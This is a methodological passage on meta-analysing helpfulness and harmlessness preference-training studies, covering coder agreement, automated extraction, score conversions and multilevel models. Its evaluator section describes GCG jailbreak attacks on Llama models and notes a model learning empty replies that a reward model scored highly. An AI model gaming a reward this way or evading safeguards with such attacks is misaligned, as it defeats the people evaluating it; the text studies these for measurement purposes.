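The ambiguous paper has fewer gaps than the clear one, but it is harder to code because its main text and appendix disagree and several entries depend on which helpful subset the team used. If the helpful comparisons came from all three subsets, the source of responses would change too.

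The small model trained on a random 30% of the comparisons and then labelled the rest. Each conversation has about four comparisons, so each one the model labelled has a $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$ chance of sharing a conversation with one it trained on. This overlap could make the model's labels look better than they would on new conversations. The coding sheet doesn't cover such overlap, but coders can record it in a notes column.

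### Agreement between coders

Two careful coders could disagree about several of these entries. One might follow the appendix and code the harmless share as 51%, while the other might follow the main text or enter "not reported". They could also disagree about whether pairs with two unsafe responses stayed in the dataset. Afzali and colleagues mention only a length filter, so one coder might infer that they did.

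For fields with a few possible values, Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of papers on which the two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected if each coder assigned values at random in the proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two coders record which subsets 20 papers used.

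| | B: all four subsets | B: another known mix | B: not reported | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: all four subsets | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A: another known mix | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| A: not reported | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 4 | 20 |

They agree on 15 papers, so $p_o = 0.75$. Expected agreement is

$$p_e = \frac{6 \times 11 + 6 \times 5 + 8 \times 4}{20^2} = 0.32,$$

which gives $\kappa = 0.43/0.68 = 0.63$. Four of the five disagreements arose because coder B assumed that an unspecified paper used everything. If B had followed the rule about missing information, agreement would have been 95% and kappa 0.92.

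Kappa can mislead when nearly all papers have the same value. Suppose two coders each find pairs that penalise over-refusal in one of 20 papers, but in different papers. They agree on 90% of papers, yet kappa is −0.05, because the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.89. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026) uses AC1 for highly unbalanced categories. But a high AC1 isn't reassuring here, because the coders never agreed that any paper has such pairs.

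The same review uses Jaccard similarity for fields with several values. This is the number of values both coders chose divided by the number at least one coder chose. If coder A lists the two base subsets and coder B lists all four subsets, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

Reviewers should calculate agreement separately for each field, before the coders discuss their differences, because a good average can hide poor agreement on the harmless share. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 536 papers in which two trained people independently coded each paper and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed on only 74% of entries on average. Having one person code everything and others check a random sample takes less work, but the sample may include few of the difficult papers. Double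 coding is most worthwhile for subsets, harmless share, response source, labels and filters.

### Automated extraction

Language models can extract this kind of information much faster than people. Park and colleagues estimate that experts would have needed about 350 hours to extract the results from their 2,694 tables. Their GPT-4o pipeline took a day and cost under $500.

Two doctoral students checked 40 of the resulting records and found that accuracy was 100% for model names, 98.8% for numerical results, 95% for dataset names and 86.3% for prompting methods. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.68. The published figures don't cover the subset field, which is the closest to what a coder needs here. Park and colleagues also asked the model to describe how each dataset was collected, but the descriptions contained many errors. The model may therefore also be unreliable for fields such as whether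 red-teamers chose the more or the less harmful response.

Cinar and colleagues compared models' coding with the final human coding of the 536 papers. GPT-5.0 was about 82% accurate overall and GPT-4.1 about 78%, but accuracy ranged from 32% to 100% across individual fields and was lower for complex or subjective ones. They suspect that the PDF conversion software missed some tables, footnotes and appendices, which would be a serious problem for preference data. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall above 0.8 on a digital health review. Precision is the share of extracted entries that are correct, and recall is the share of correct entries that the system finds.

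The best recent results come from *AutoAnalysis*, which used GPT-6 Astra to read papers and extract data. An auditing agent built on a different company's model, Claude Fable 5.1, rechecked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of screening decisions and 83% of full-text decisions, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even with no errors found in 30 papers, up to about 10% of all papers could contain one. The audit gives no accuracy figure for moderators, which include the study features recorded on a data coding sheet. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits of moderator coding and warn that models from different families may make similar mistakes.

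Current models are probably good enough to find candidate papers and copy scores, with spot checks. A model can also draft the data fields if it has the full appendix and the code, and if it must quote a passage for every entry or answer "not reported". People should check every inferred value and any field on which two models disagree. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because both models could fill a gap with the same default.

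## Converting reported scores into comparable effects

Papers on helpfulness and harmlessness report refusal rates, safety rates, win rates, Elo scores or reward-model scores. Simple formulas convert between some of these, but two numbers on the same scale can still measure different things.

| Reported measure | Convert to | What the paper has to give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal rate on safe prompts | Log odds ratio for helpfulness | Both models' rates, number of prompts |
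| Refusal, safety or attack success rate on unsafe prompts | Log odds ratio for harmlessness | The same, plus the evaluator |
| Win rate | Log odds of winning | Number of comparisons, kind of prompt, treatment of ties |
| Elo score | Log odds of winning | Both models' scores from one set of comparisons |
| Reward-model score | Standardized mean difference | Means, standard deviations, number of responses |

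A meta-analyst can pool win rates with Elo scores, but not with refusal rates. A win rate measures how often raters prefer one model's responses to another's, while a refusal rate measures a single behaviour.

### Refusal and safety rates

If model A refuses a share $p_A$ of $n_A$ prompts and model B a share $p_B$ of $n_B$, the log odds ratio and its standard error are

$$\ln \text{OR} = \ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A p_A(1-p_A)} + \frac{1}{n_B p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

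Replacing a safety rate with an attack success rate changes only the sign of the effect, so coders should choose signs that make improvements positive. For safe prompts, an improvement means fewer refusals.

The log odds ratio can't be calculated when either model's refusal rate is 0% or 100%. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (refusals and non-refusals for both models). If model A refuses all 200 unsafe prompts and model B refuses 190, the corrected log odds ratio is 3.1, but its standard error is 1.5.

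For a real example, take the two GPT-2 models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on the full and filtered versions of HH-RLHF. They refused 61.24% and 49.18% of unsafe XSTest prompts:

$$\ln\frac{0.6124}{0.3876} - \ln\frac{0.4918}{0.5082} = 0.457 + 0.033 = 0.49$$

### The standard error of the example

XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, and the team sampled 25 responses to each, or 5,000 per model. Setting $n$ to 5,000 gives a standard error of 0.04, while setting it to 200 gives 0.20. Since a pooled average usually weights studies by $1/SE^2$, using 5,000 would give this experiment 25 times as much weight.

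Responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, so 25 of them give less information than responses to 25 different prompts. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, rejects pooling them as if they were independent. Survey statisticians correct for the similarity by multiplying the variance by the design effect, $1 + \rho(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. *GYROval* (2026) cites the design effect in arguing for analysis prompt by prompt.

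| $\rho$ | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.04 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 556 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 15.4 | 325 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 25 | 200 | 0.20 |

The second row matches one of Miller's examples, in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The third row is a rough estimate from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), which tested four chat models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling settings. The label (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts. The results for Llama 3.1 8B at the highest temperature, the most random setting, imply a $\rho$ of about 0.6. GPT-2 probably refuses more erratically, which would make $\rho$ lower.

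The table also ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. If they tend to refuse the same ones, the difference between them is more certain than the formula implies. Miller gives the paired version:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

With a correlation $r$ of 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.14, and it could fall further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging 25 responses removes most of that randomness, so a paired standard error of about 0.10 is plausible here. However, Wang's examples are coding and maths tests, and calculating a paired standard error requires results for each prompt, which papers seldom report.

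None of these figures includes the variation between training runs. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two runs that differed only in their random seed had XSTest over-refusal rates up to 8 percentage points apart and harmful response rates up to 2.3 points apart. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. If those scores are proportions, the gap is 0.52 in log odds, slightly more than the effect in the GPT-2 example.

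Suppose that repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. With one run per model, this adds $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$ to the variance. The paired standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.17, and the unpaired one from 0.20 to 0.25. The original 0.20 is therefore much closer to the correct standard error than 0.04 is, partly because it happens to be large enough to allow for training variation. With a standard error of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval for the example runs from about 0 to 1, whereas 0.04 would have given 0.41 to 0.57.

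Reducing the variation from training takes more training runs, not more responses per prompt, and the analysis has to treat each run as a unit. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) does this by training each method with the same five seeds. It then repeatedly draws a random sample of seeds, with replacement, and a random sample of prompts within each seed.

### Win rates and Elo scores

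Elo scores come from chess. The difference $\Delta$ between two models' scores determines how often the first should win:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}, \qquad \Delta = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Bai and colleagues print the Elo win-rate formula without a minus sign in the exponent, so their $\Delta$ must be the opponent's score minus the model's. Their crowdworkers preferred the final chatbot's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 49 Elo points. Dividing an Elo difference by 174 gives the log odds of winning, here 0.28. For $n$ independent comparisons and a win rate of $w$, the standard error of the log odds is $1/\sqrt{n\,w(1-w)}$.

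Two models' win rates against the same opponent also give an estimate of how often one would beat the other. In the DPO experiments by Pan and colleagues, for example, improving the chosen responses raised the win rate against fixed reference answers from 25.8% to 36.5%. The log odds differ by 0.50, so the better model should win about 62% of direct comparisons. This assumes that a single strength score per model explains all the results. That may not hold if one opponent is unusually cautious and raters disagree about caution.

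The prompts determine which outcome a win rate measures. A win rate on red-team prompts can count towards harmlessness and one on ordinary requests towards helpfulness, but a win rate on a mixture of the two can't be assigned to either outcome.

### Reward-model scores

Fang and colleagues report reward scores of around 50 to 60 on HH-RLHF, and Xu and colleagues report scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Averaging a 2.4-point lead from the first paper with a 0.1-point lead from the second would be meaningless. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so Bai and colleagues added an offset to give their reward models the same mean before comparing them. The size of a point also varies, since one developer may map scores to the range from 0 to 1 and another may leave them unbounded.

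The standardized mean difference removes both the offset and the unit:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s}, \quad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{2}}, \quad SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}+\frac{\text{SMD}^2}{2(n_A+n_B)}}$$

This version of $s$ is for groups of equal size. If one reward model gives two chatbots average scores of 3 and 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and another gives them 60 and 55 with a standard deviation of 10, the SMD is 0.5 in both cases. With 200 responses per chatbot, the standard error of each SMD is 0.10.

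The standard deviation used to calculate a standardized mean difference (SMD) must be the one across individual responses. Many papers instead report the standard deviation across repeated runs, which is much smaller. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained models that search for information before answering. Rewarding helpfulness as well as safety raised the average helpfulness rating of safe answers from 1.81 to 2.69 on a four-point scale. The standard deviations across three runs were 0.03 and 0.00, and pooling them to calculate the SMD would give a value of about 40.

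Standardizing doesn't make scores fully comparable. The spread of scores includes differences between prompts, which the training loss leaves partly arbitrary, so the same improvement has a smaller SMD on a varied set of prompts than on a uniform one. Two reward models may also have learned to reward different things, and rescaling can't fix that. If a paper reports how often model A's response outscored model B's on the same prompt, that win rate is the better choice because it doesn't require a unit or a standard deviation.

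Bai and colleagues equate one point of their reward score with 174 Elo points. This is valid only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. Theirs was well calibrated when trained on helpfulness data alone and slightly underconfident when trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, but it became unreliable at very high scores. Applying the conversion to another team's reward model requires a similar check.

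### Two outcomes, one analysis

Consider two invented models tested on XSTest. Their average scores are identical.

| | Refuses unsafe prompts | Answers safe prompts | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Log odds ratio, A against B | 1.35 | −0.98 | – |
| Standard error | 0.28 | 0.20 | – |

A meta-analysis of the averages would record no difference, although model A is much safer and much less useful. In real studies, too, one measure can improve while the other worsens, though by smaller amounts. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, ran DPO with five seeds on 465 pairs they had labelled using fixed rules. Refusal of benign prompts improved, falling from 45.2% to 40.8%, but refusal of toxic prompts also fell, from 86.1% to 85.0%. Combined accuracy over all test prompts would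 rise from 65% to 68%, so reporting only that figure would hide the small loss of safety.

A bivariate meta-analysis keeps the two effects separate but estimates them together. Each comparison $i$ contributes a pair of effects, $y_i$, and a covariance matrix for their sampling errors:

$$y_i = \begin{pmatrix} y_{i,\text{help}} \\ y_{i,\text{harm}} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_i = \begin{pmatrix} s_1^2 & r\,s_1 s_2 \\ r\,s_1 s_2 & s_2^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

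Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors for helpfulness and harmlessness, and $r$ is the correlation between the two errors. A second matrix, $T$, describes how the true effects vary between studies:

$$y_i \sim N(\mu,\; V_i + T), \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} \tau_1^2 & \kappa\,\tau_1\tau_2 \\ \kappa\,\tau_1\tau_2 & \tau_2^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the correlation $\kappa$ is strongly negative, changes that increase harmlessness more than average tend to increase helpfulness less than average, which is the tradeoff between the two.

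Papers almost never report $r$. If safe and unsafe prompts are separate sets, the choice of prompts contributes little correlation. Training can contribute a negative one, because a run that by chance refuses more of everything looks safer and less helpful. With $r = -0.5$, the matrix for the invented models is

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.042 & -0.029 \\ -0.029 & 0.079 \end{pmatrix}$$

If an analyst assumes $r = 0$ when it is −0.5, the correlation due to chance variation between runs will be included in $\kappa$ and look like a true tradeoff. Studies with several seeds, such as Lyu and Rahmani's, could provide an estimate of $r$, though five runs give only a rough one. Until better estimates exist, it makes sense to repeat the analysis with values such as 0, −0.3 and −0.6 and report how much $\kappa$ changes.

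### How the evaluator changes the result

All of these formulas depend on what researchers count as a refusal or a harmful answer. The GPT-2 example used string matching, which searches for stock phrases and can count an apology for not understanding as a refusal. Suppose such apologies made up 10 of the 61 percentage points for the first GPT-2 model and 5 of the 49 for the second. Removing them would reduce the log odds ratio from 0.49 to 0.28.

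String matching also misses refusals that don't use a listed phrase. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured over-refusal in Gemma models by string matching and with Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe text. For the base model, string matching gave 0.4% and the classifier gave 3.2%. For fine-tuned models, string matching usually gave the higher figure. If an evaluator's error changes direction after training, it can distort comparisons of a model before and after training.

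Still, simple refusals are fairly easy to detect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labelled responses to all 450 XSTest prompts and agreed unanimously on 401. String matching gave the same label as the three people on 90.0% of those 401, and the classifier WildGuard did so on 96.3%. Many of the responses they disagreed on were hard to classify, such as one that asked for more details before recommending a restaurant. Two language models used as judges in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) also agreed well about refusal, with a kappa of 0.88 over 7,200 responses.

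Judgements of harm vary more. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven safety judges on the same data and found an overall kappa of about 0.23, with pairwise values from 0.03 to 0.67. Judges with similar averages can still disagree about individual responses. Three classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses, but two of the three pairwise kappas were only 0.47 and 0.48.

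*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration. The researchers attacked two Llama chat models with GCG, which adds an automatically generated string to a harmful request. They then applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses. One of the researchers also labelled the responses by hand as a reference. The last column was calculated for this report, and a positive number means Llama 3 looks less safe than the other model.

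| Evaluator | Llama 2, attacks that succeed | Llama 3, attacks that succeed | Log odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human label | 4.2% | 5.0% | 0.2 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | −0.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.8 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama 3 responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human label counted as safe, and 32 of these seem to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. OpenAI Moderation scores the response without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. The other six evaluators placed the two models within a point of each other, which suggests that HarmBench and OpenAI Moderation are outliers. But a paper normally uses one evaluator, so its readers can't tell whether that evaluator is an outlier.

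The choice of cut-off also changes the reported attack success rate. One judge in the same study rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting a rating of 3 or more as a successful attack gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

Using the same evaluator for both models doesn't solve the problem completely. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark's documentation warns against reading its absolute rates as precise, but considers relative grades stable enough to use. That is reasonable for rankings, but the size of an effect still suffers. If two models truly give unsafe responses 10% and 20% of the time, this evaluator would report about 42% and 47%, and the log odds ratio would shrink from 0.81 to 0.19. When a paper reports both error rates, a coder can estimate the true rate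 from the observed rate $q$:

$$p = \frac{q - f_{\text{safe}}}{1 - f_{\text{safe}} - f_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

Here $f_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of safe responses that the evaluator flags, and $f_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the share of unsafe ones that it passes. The correction works only if the error rates are the same for both models, and training can change them. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions until some answered safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, by contrast, the reward model gave high scores to the empty replies that the Gemma model learned to give. Before accepting an extreme safety score, coders should read a few outputs if the paper prints them.

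Bias from reward models is harder to spot because it can vary with the training data. Even the second reward model in the split-dataset test by Bai and colleagues was not neutral, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers. At one stage, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

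HH-RLHF reflects the preferences of a small group of raters, so a reward model or chatbot trained on it partly reproduces those preferences. If that reward model compares that chatbot with one trained on UltraFeedback, the HH-RLHF chatbot has an advantage that might disappear with other raters. A meta-analysis would count this advantage as an effect of the training data. The coding sheet should therefore record the evaluator, its version, any judge prompt and cut-off, and whether the evaluator shares training data with either chatbot.

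## Estimating the share of variation due to data

After coding and conversion, a meta-analyst has a table with one row per trained model, showing its paper, training data, method and results. The next step is to estimate how much of the variation in the results is due to the training data. This takes only simple arithmetic for a single experiment that trains every model on every dataset.

### A share worked out by hand

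Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three base models on three versions of HH-RLHF. The table shows how often each of the nine trained models refused the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

| Base model | Helpful only | Full | Filtered | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.08% | 61.24% | 49.18% | 36.83% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.40% | 44.24% | 39.34% | 28.33% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.98% | 62.54% | 59.30% | 40.94% |
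| Average | 0.82% | 56.01% | 49.27% | 35.37% |

The total variation is the sum of the nine squared distances from the overall average of 35.37, which is 5,847. If only the data mattered, every model would score its column's average, and the variation would be

$$3\left[(0.82-35.37)^2 + (56.01-35.37)^2 + (49.27-35.37)^2\right] = 5{,}439$$

If only the base model mattered, every model would score its row's average:

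$$3\left[(36.83-35.37)^2 + (28.33-35.37)^2 + (40.94-35.37)^2\right] = 248$$

The data versions therefore account for 5,439/5,847, or 93%, of the variation, and the base models for 4%. The remaining 3% combines chance with the interaction between data version and base model. We can't separate the two with only one trained model per cell.

Now leave out the helpful-only column. The average of the other six models is 52.64 and their total variation is 476. The data versions contribute

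$$3\left[(56.01-52.64)^2 + (49.27-52.64)^2\right] = 68,$$

or 14%. The base models, whose averages are now 55.21, 41.79 and 60.92, contribute 386, or 81%. Refusal of safe prompts follows the same pattern. The data's share falls from 86% to 15%, and the base models' share rises from 8% to 68%.

The six remaining models are the same in both calculations. The share changed because the full and filtered versions are much more like each other than like the helpful-only version. So "data explains 93%" is incomplete without the range of red-team comparisons, which here runs from none to roughly a quarter of the dataset.

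The share of variation due to data also depends on how often each version of the data occurs. The average difference between the helpful-only and full versions is $D = 55$ percentage points. If a fraction $p$ of the models in a synthesis used the helpful-only version and the rest used the full version, the variance due to data would be $p(1-p)D^2$. That is about 760 if half the models used each version, but only about 145 if one in twenty used helpful-only data. The 55-point difference doesn't depend on $p$, so it belongs next to the share in any report.

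This table compares the effect of data with that of base models. The same calculation can compare data with method in the grids that include both DPO and PPO. In the PKU-SafeRLHF safety rates from Xu and colleagues, data accounts for 20% of the variation, method for 44%, and interaction plus chance for 36%. In the five-dataset safety scores from Ivison and colleagues, data accounts for 89% and method for 2%.

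### The three-level model

Rows from different papers need a more careful treatment. Some results are more precise than others, and results from one paper tend to resemble each other because they share a base model, test prompts and an evaluator. *A Guide to Conducting a Meta-Analysis with Non-Independent Effect Sizes* recommends a three-level model for results that are grouped in this way:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_j + w_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

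Here $y_{ij}$ is the result for model $i$ in paper $j$, such as the log odds that it refuses a safe prompt, and $\beta_0$ is the overall average. $u_j$ is the amount by which paper $j$ differs from that average, perhaps because its base model refuses unusually often. $w_{ij}$ is the true difference between model $i$ and its paper's average, and $e_{ij}$ is sampling error, whose variance comes from the standard errors in the previous section. The analysis estimates the other two variances, $\tau_u^2$ between papers and $\tau_w^2$ within them. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) explains that the total variation is the sum of all three variances.

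The guide applies the model to 60 correlations between intelligence and problem-solving from 44 studies. Differences between studies made up 51% of the variation and differences within studies 45%, which leaves about 4% for sampling error.

The software paper *metaSEM* gives the general form with moderators. With one moderator for data, one for method, and their interaction, it becomes

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_{ij} + \beta_2 M_{ij} + \beta_3 D_{ij}M_{ij} + u_j + w_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

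Let $D$ be the harmless share, from 0 to 1, and let $M$ be 0 for DPO and 1 for a new method. Then $\beta_1$ is the effect of the harmless share under DPO, $\beta_2$ is the effect of the new method with no harmlessness data, and $\beta_3$ is how much the new method's effect changes as the harmless share rises.

The refusal rates in the first and third invented papers from the background section give $\beta_1 \approx 3.4$, $\beta_2 \approx 0.35$ and $\beta_3 \approx -2.5$. The new method's effect is $\beta_2 + \beta_3 D$, which is −0.89 when the share $D$ is 50% and 0.11 when it is 10%, as in the original table.

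Subtracting the DPO result from the new method's result in the same paper cancels $\beta_0$, $\beta_1 D$ and $u_j$. In a meta-analysis of these differences, the choice of data therefore matters only through the interaction between data and method, $\beta_3$. Data could explain most of the variation in refusal rates but almost none of the variation in methods' advantages over DPO, so the two shares need separate estimates.

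### The share explained and its uncertainty

In a meta-regression, the share explained is the proportional fall in heterogeneity when moderators enter the model:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\tau^2_{u,\text{with}} + \tau^2_{w,\text{with}}}{\tau^2_{u,\text{without}} + \tau^2_{w,\text{without}}}$$

The guide to non-independent effects calculates it separately at each level, which shows whether a moderator explains differences between papers or within them. Unlike the calculation by hand, $R^2$ leaves sampling error out of the total. An invented synthesis might produce these figures:

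| Moderators in the model | $\tau_u^2$ | $\tau_w^2$ | Sum | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – |
| Data | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 47.5% |
| Method | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 22.5% |
| Data and method | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 62.5% |
| Data, method and interaction | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 75% |

Data explains 47.5% of the variation if it enters the model first, but 40% if it enters after method. The 7.5-point difference could be due to either, because data and method are partly confounded. Their interaction explains another 12.5 points, which are due to neither alone. Publishing the whole table is better, because an analyst who enters data first and stops there would report only the higher figure.

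These estimates are very uncertain in small samples. *Confidence Intervals for R^2 in Meta-Regression Models*, a guide for users of the metafor statistics package, gives an example with 46 studies of writing exercises in schools and four moderators. The moderators explained 18.3% of the heterogeneity, with a 95% interval from 0% to 57.6%. The interval comes from refitting the model to each of 10,000 random samples of the studies, drawn with replacement. Many of these samples gave a share near 0% or 100%.

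*Estimation of the predictive power of the model in mixed-effects meta-regression* (Lopez-Lopez, Marin-Martinez and colleagues, 2014) found in simulations that at least 20 studies are needed to estimate heterogeneity precisely, and at least 40 to estimate the share explained precisely. The writing example shows that 40 may not be enough. When several results come from the same paper, the resampling should draw whole papers.

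### Robust standard errors

Results from one paper can also share errors, such as those from a common baseline. The three-level model treats sampling errors as independent, and papers seldom report the correlations needed to correct this. Robust variance estimation, which Fisher (2015), in *robumeta*, implements for meta-analysis, adjusts the standard errors without needing those correlations. For a simple average of $N$ effects, ignoring small-sample corrections, the formula is

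$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_j \Big(\sum_i r_{ij}\Big)^2$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the difference between an effect and the average. The formula adds up the differences within each paper before squaring. If one paper has three effects that are all 0.3 too high, it contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to the sum. Treated as independent, the same effects would contribute only $3 \times 0.3^2 = 0.27$.

The correction matters most for moderators that vary within papers. Fernández-Castilla, López-López and Rubio-Aparicio (2026), in *Meta-regression with categorical moderators and dependent effect sizes*, simulated a moderator whose effect averaged zero but differed from study to study. The usual three-level model had a false positive rate of 27%, against a target of 5%. Robust standard errors reduced the rate to 6%, and letting the moderator's effect vary between studies, without robust errors, reduced it to 8%.

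In the same paper's real example, on peer assessment in schools, the p-value for one moderator ranged from below 0.001 to 0.78 depending on the method of analysis. A meta-analyst should therefore choose the method before seeing the results. Fernández-Castilla and colleagues recommend the three-level model with robust errors, but warn that p-values become unreliable when the adjusted degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind an estimate) fall below 4. This can happen even with many papers if nearly all of them used the same kind of data.

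### Comparisons within and between papers

Suppose one team trains the same model on helpful-only data and on the full release. The difference between the two models' refusal rates mostly reflects the data, while the same difference between two papers is much weaker evidence. A single coefficient for harmless share blends both comparisons. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* gives a model that separates them:

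$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_W (D_{ij} - \bar{D}_j) + \beta_B \bar{D}_j + u_j + w_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{D}_j$ is the average harmless share in paper $j$. If a paper reports two models trained on shares of 0% and 26%, the average is 13% and the models' centred values are −13 and +13 points. The within-paper effect $\beta_W$ is estimated from such differences between models in the same paper, while $\beta_B$ is estimated from differences between the papers' averages. A paper with only one dataset has a centred value of zero, so it contributes nothing to $\beta_W$.

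*A meta-analysis of the validity of the Head-Toes-Knees-Shoulders task*, which covers a test for young children, separates its moderators in this way. If $\beta_B$ and $\beta_W$ clearly differ, papers with more harmlessness data probably also differ from the others in some other way, and $\beta_W$ is the better estimate of the effect of data.

A typical methods paper compares several methods on one dataset, so method varies mostly within papers and data mostly between them. This makes the effect of data harder to estimate and to detect. In simulations by Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, the three-level model with robust errors detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations 70% of the time when the moderator varied within studies, but only 28% of the time when it varied between them. A meta-analysis could therefore find an effect of method but not of data just because of this difference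 in power.

### When data and method can't be separated

In this invented example, each method appears with only one dataset.

| Paper | Training data | Method | Refuses safe prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Helpful only | A | 5% |
| 2 | Helpful only | A | 5% |
| 3 | Full HH-RLHF | B | 27% |
| 4 | Full HH-RLHF | B | 27% |

The two pairs of papers differ by about 2 in log odds. The full dataset might add 2 and method B nothing, or the reverse, or the dataset might add 5 while method B subtracts 3. These all fit equally well because the columns for data and method carry the same information. Adding more papers of the same two kinds wouldn't separate the two effects.

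Overlap between the papers would help. If papers 3 and 4 also train a model with method A on the full dataset, the difference between A and B within those papers gives the effect of method on that dataset. Comparing method A across all four papers then estimates the effect of data, but this estimate still relies on differences between papers. A fifth paper that trains method A on both datasets would provide a within-paper estimate. Estimating the interaction between method and data also requires results for method B on helpful-only data, so that all four combinations occur.

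A common baseline such as DPO often provides some of this overlap, which is a good reason to code baselines as carefully as new methods. Before fitting a model, the analyst should count the papers in each combination of data and method. If a combination has only one paper, the software may still estimate the interaction, but the estimate will depend entirely on that paper.

### Two meta-analyses to learn from

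*AutoAnalysis* shows how to fit such a model at scale. Its October 2026 run included 1,955 effects. Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model with robust standard errors clustered by experiment, so all effects from one experiment count as a group. They also checked the results with errors clustered by paper. For preference training, clustering by paper is the safer default because experiments in a paper usually share code and base models.

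*AutoAnalysis* fits a separate regression for each moderator and drops any category with fewer than three effects or fewer than two experiments. It treats differences between categories as descriptive because the moderators overlap and it doesn't correct for the number of tests. The same caution is appropriate when estimating the share of variation due to data, but that estimate requires a single model that includes both data and method. *AutoAnalysis* also omits effects for which a paper doesn't report the moderator. With HH-RLHF, this could remove many of the papers, so the omitted ones need a separate analysis.

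*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is the more relevant case for a small literature. It covers seven studies, with 12 effects, that compared the persuasiveness of language models and people. The average difference was close to zero, but $I^2$ was 76%, so the true effects varied considerably.

The language model, the conversation format and the topic had no significant effect when each was tested alone. Together they explained 82% of the heterogeneity, and several effects became significant. GPT-3 models looked 0.06 standard deviations less persuasive than GPT-4 models before adjustment for format and topic, but 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive after it.

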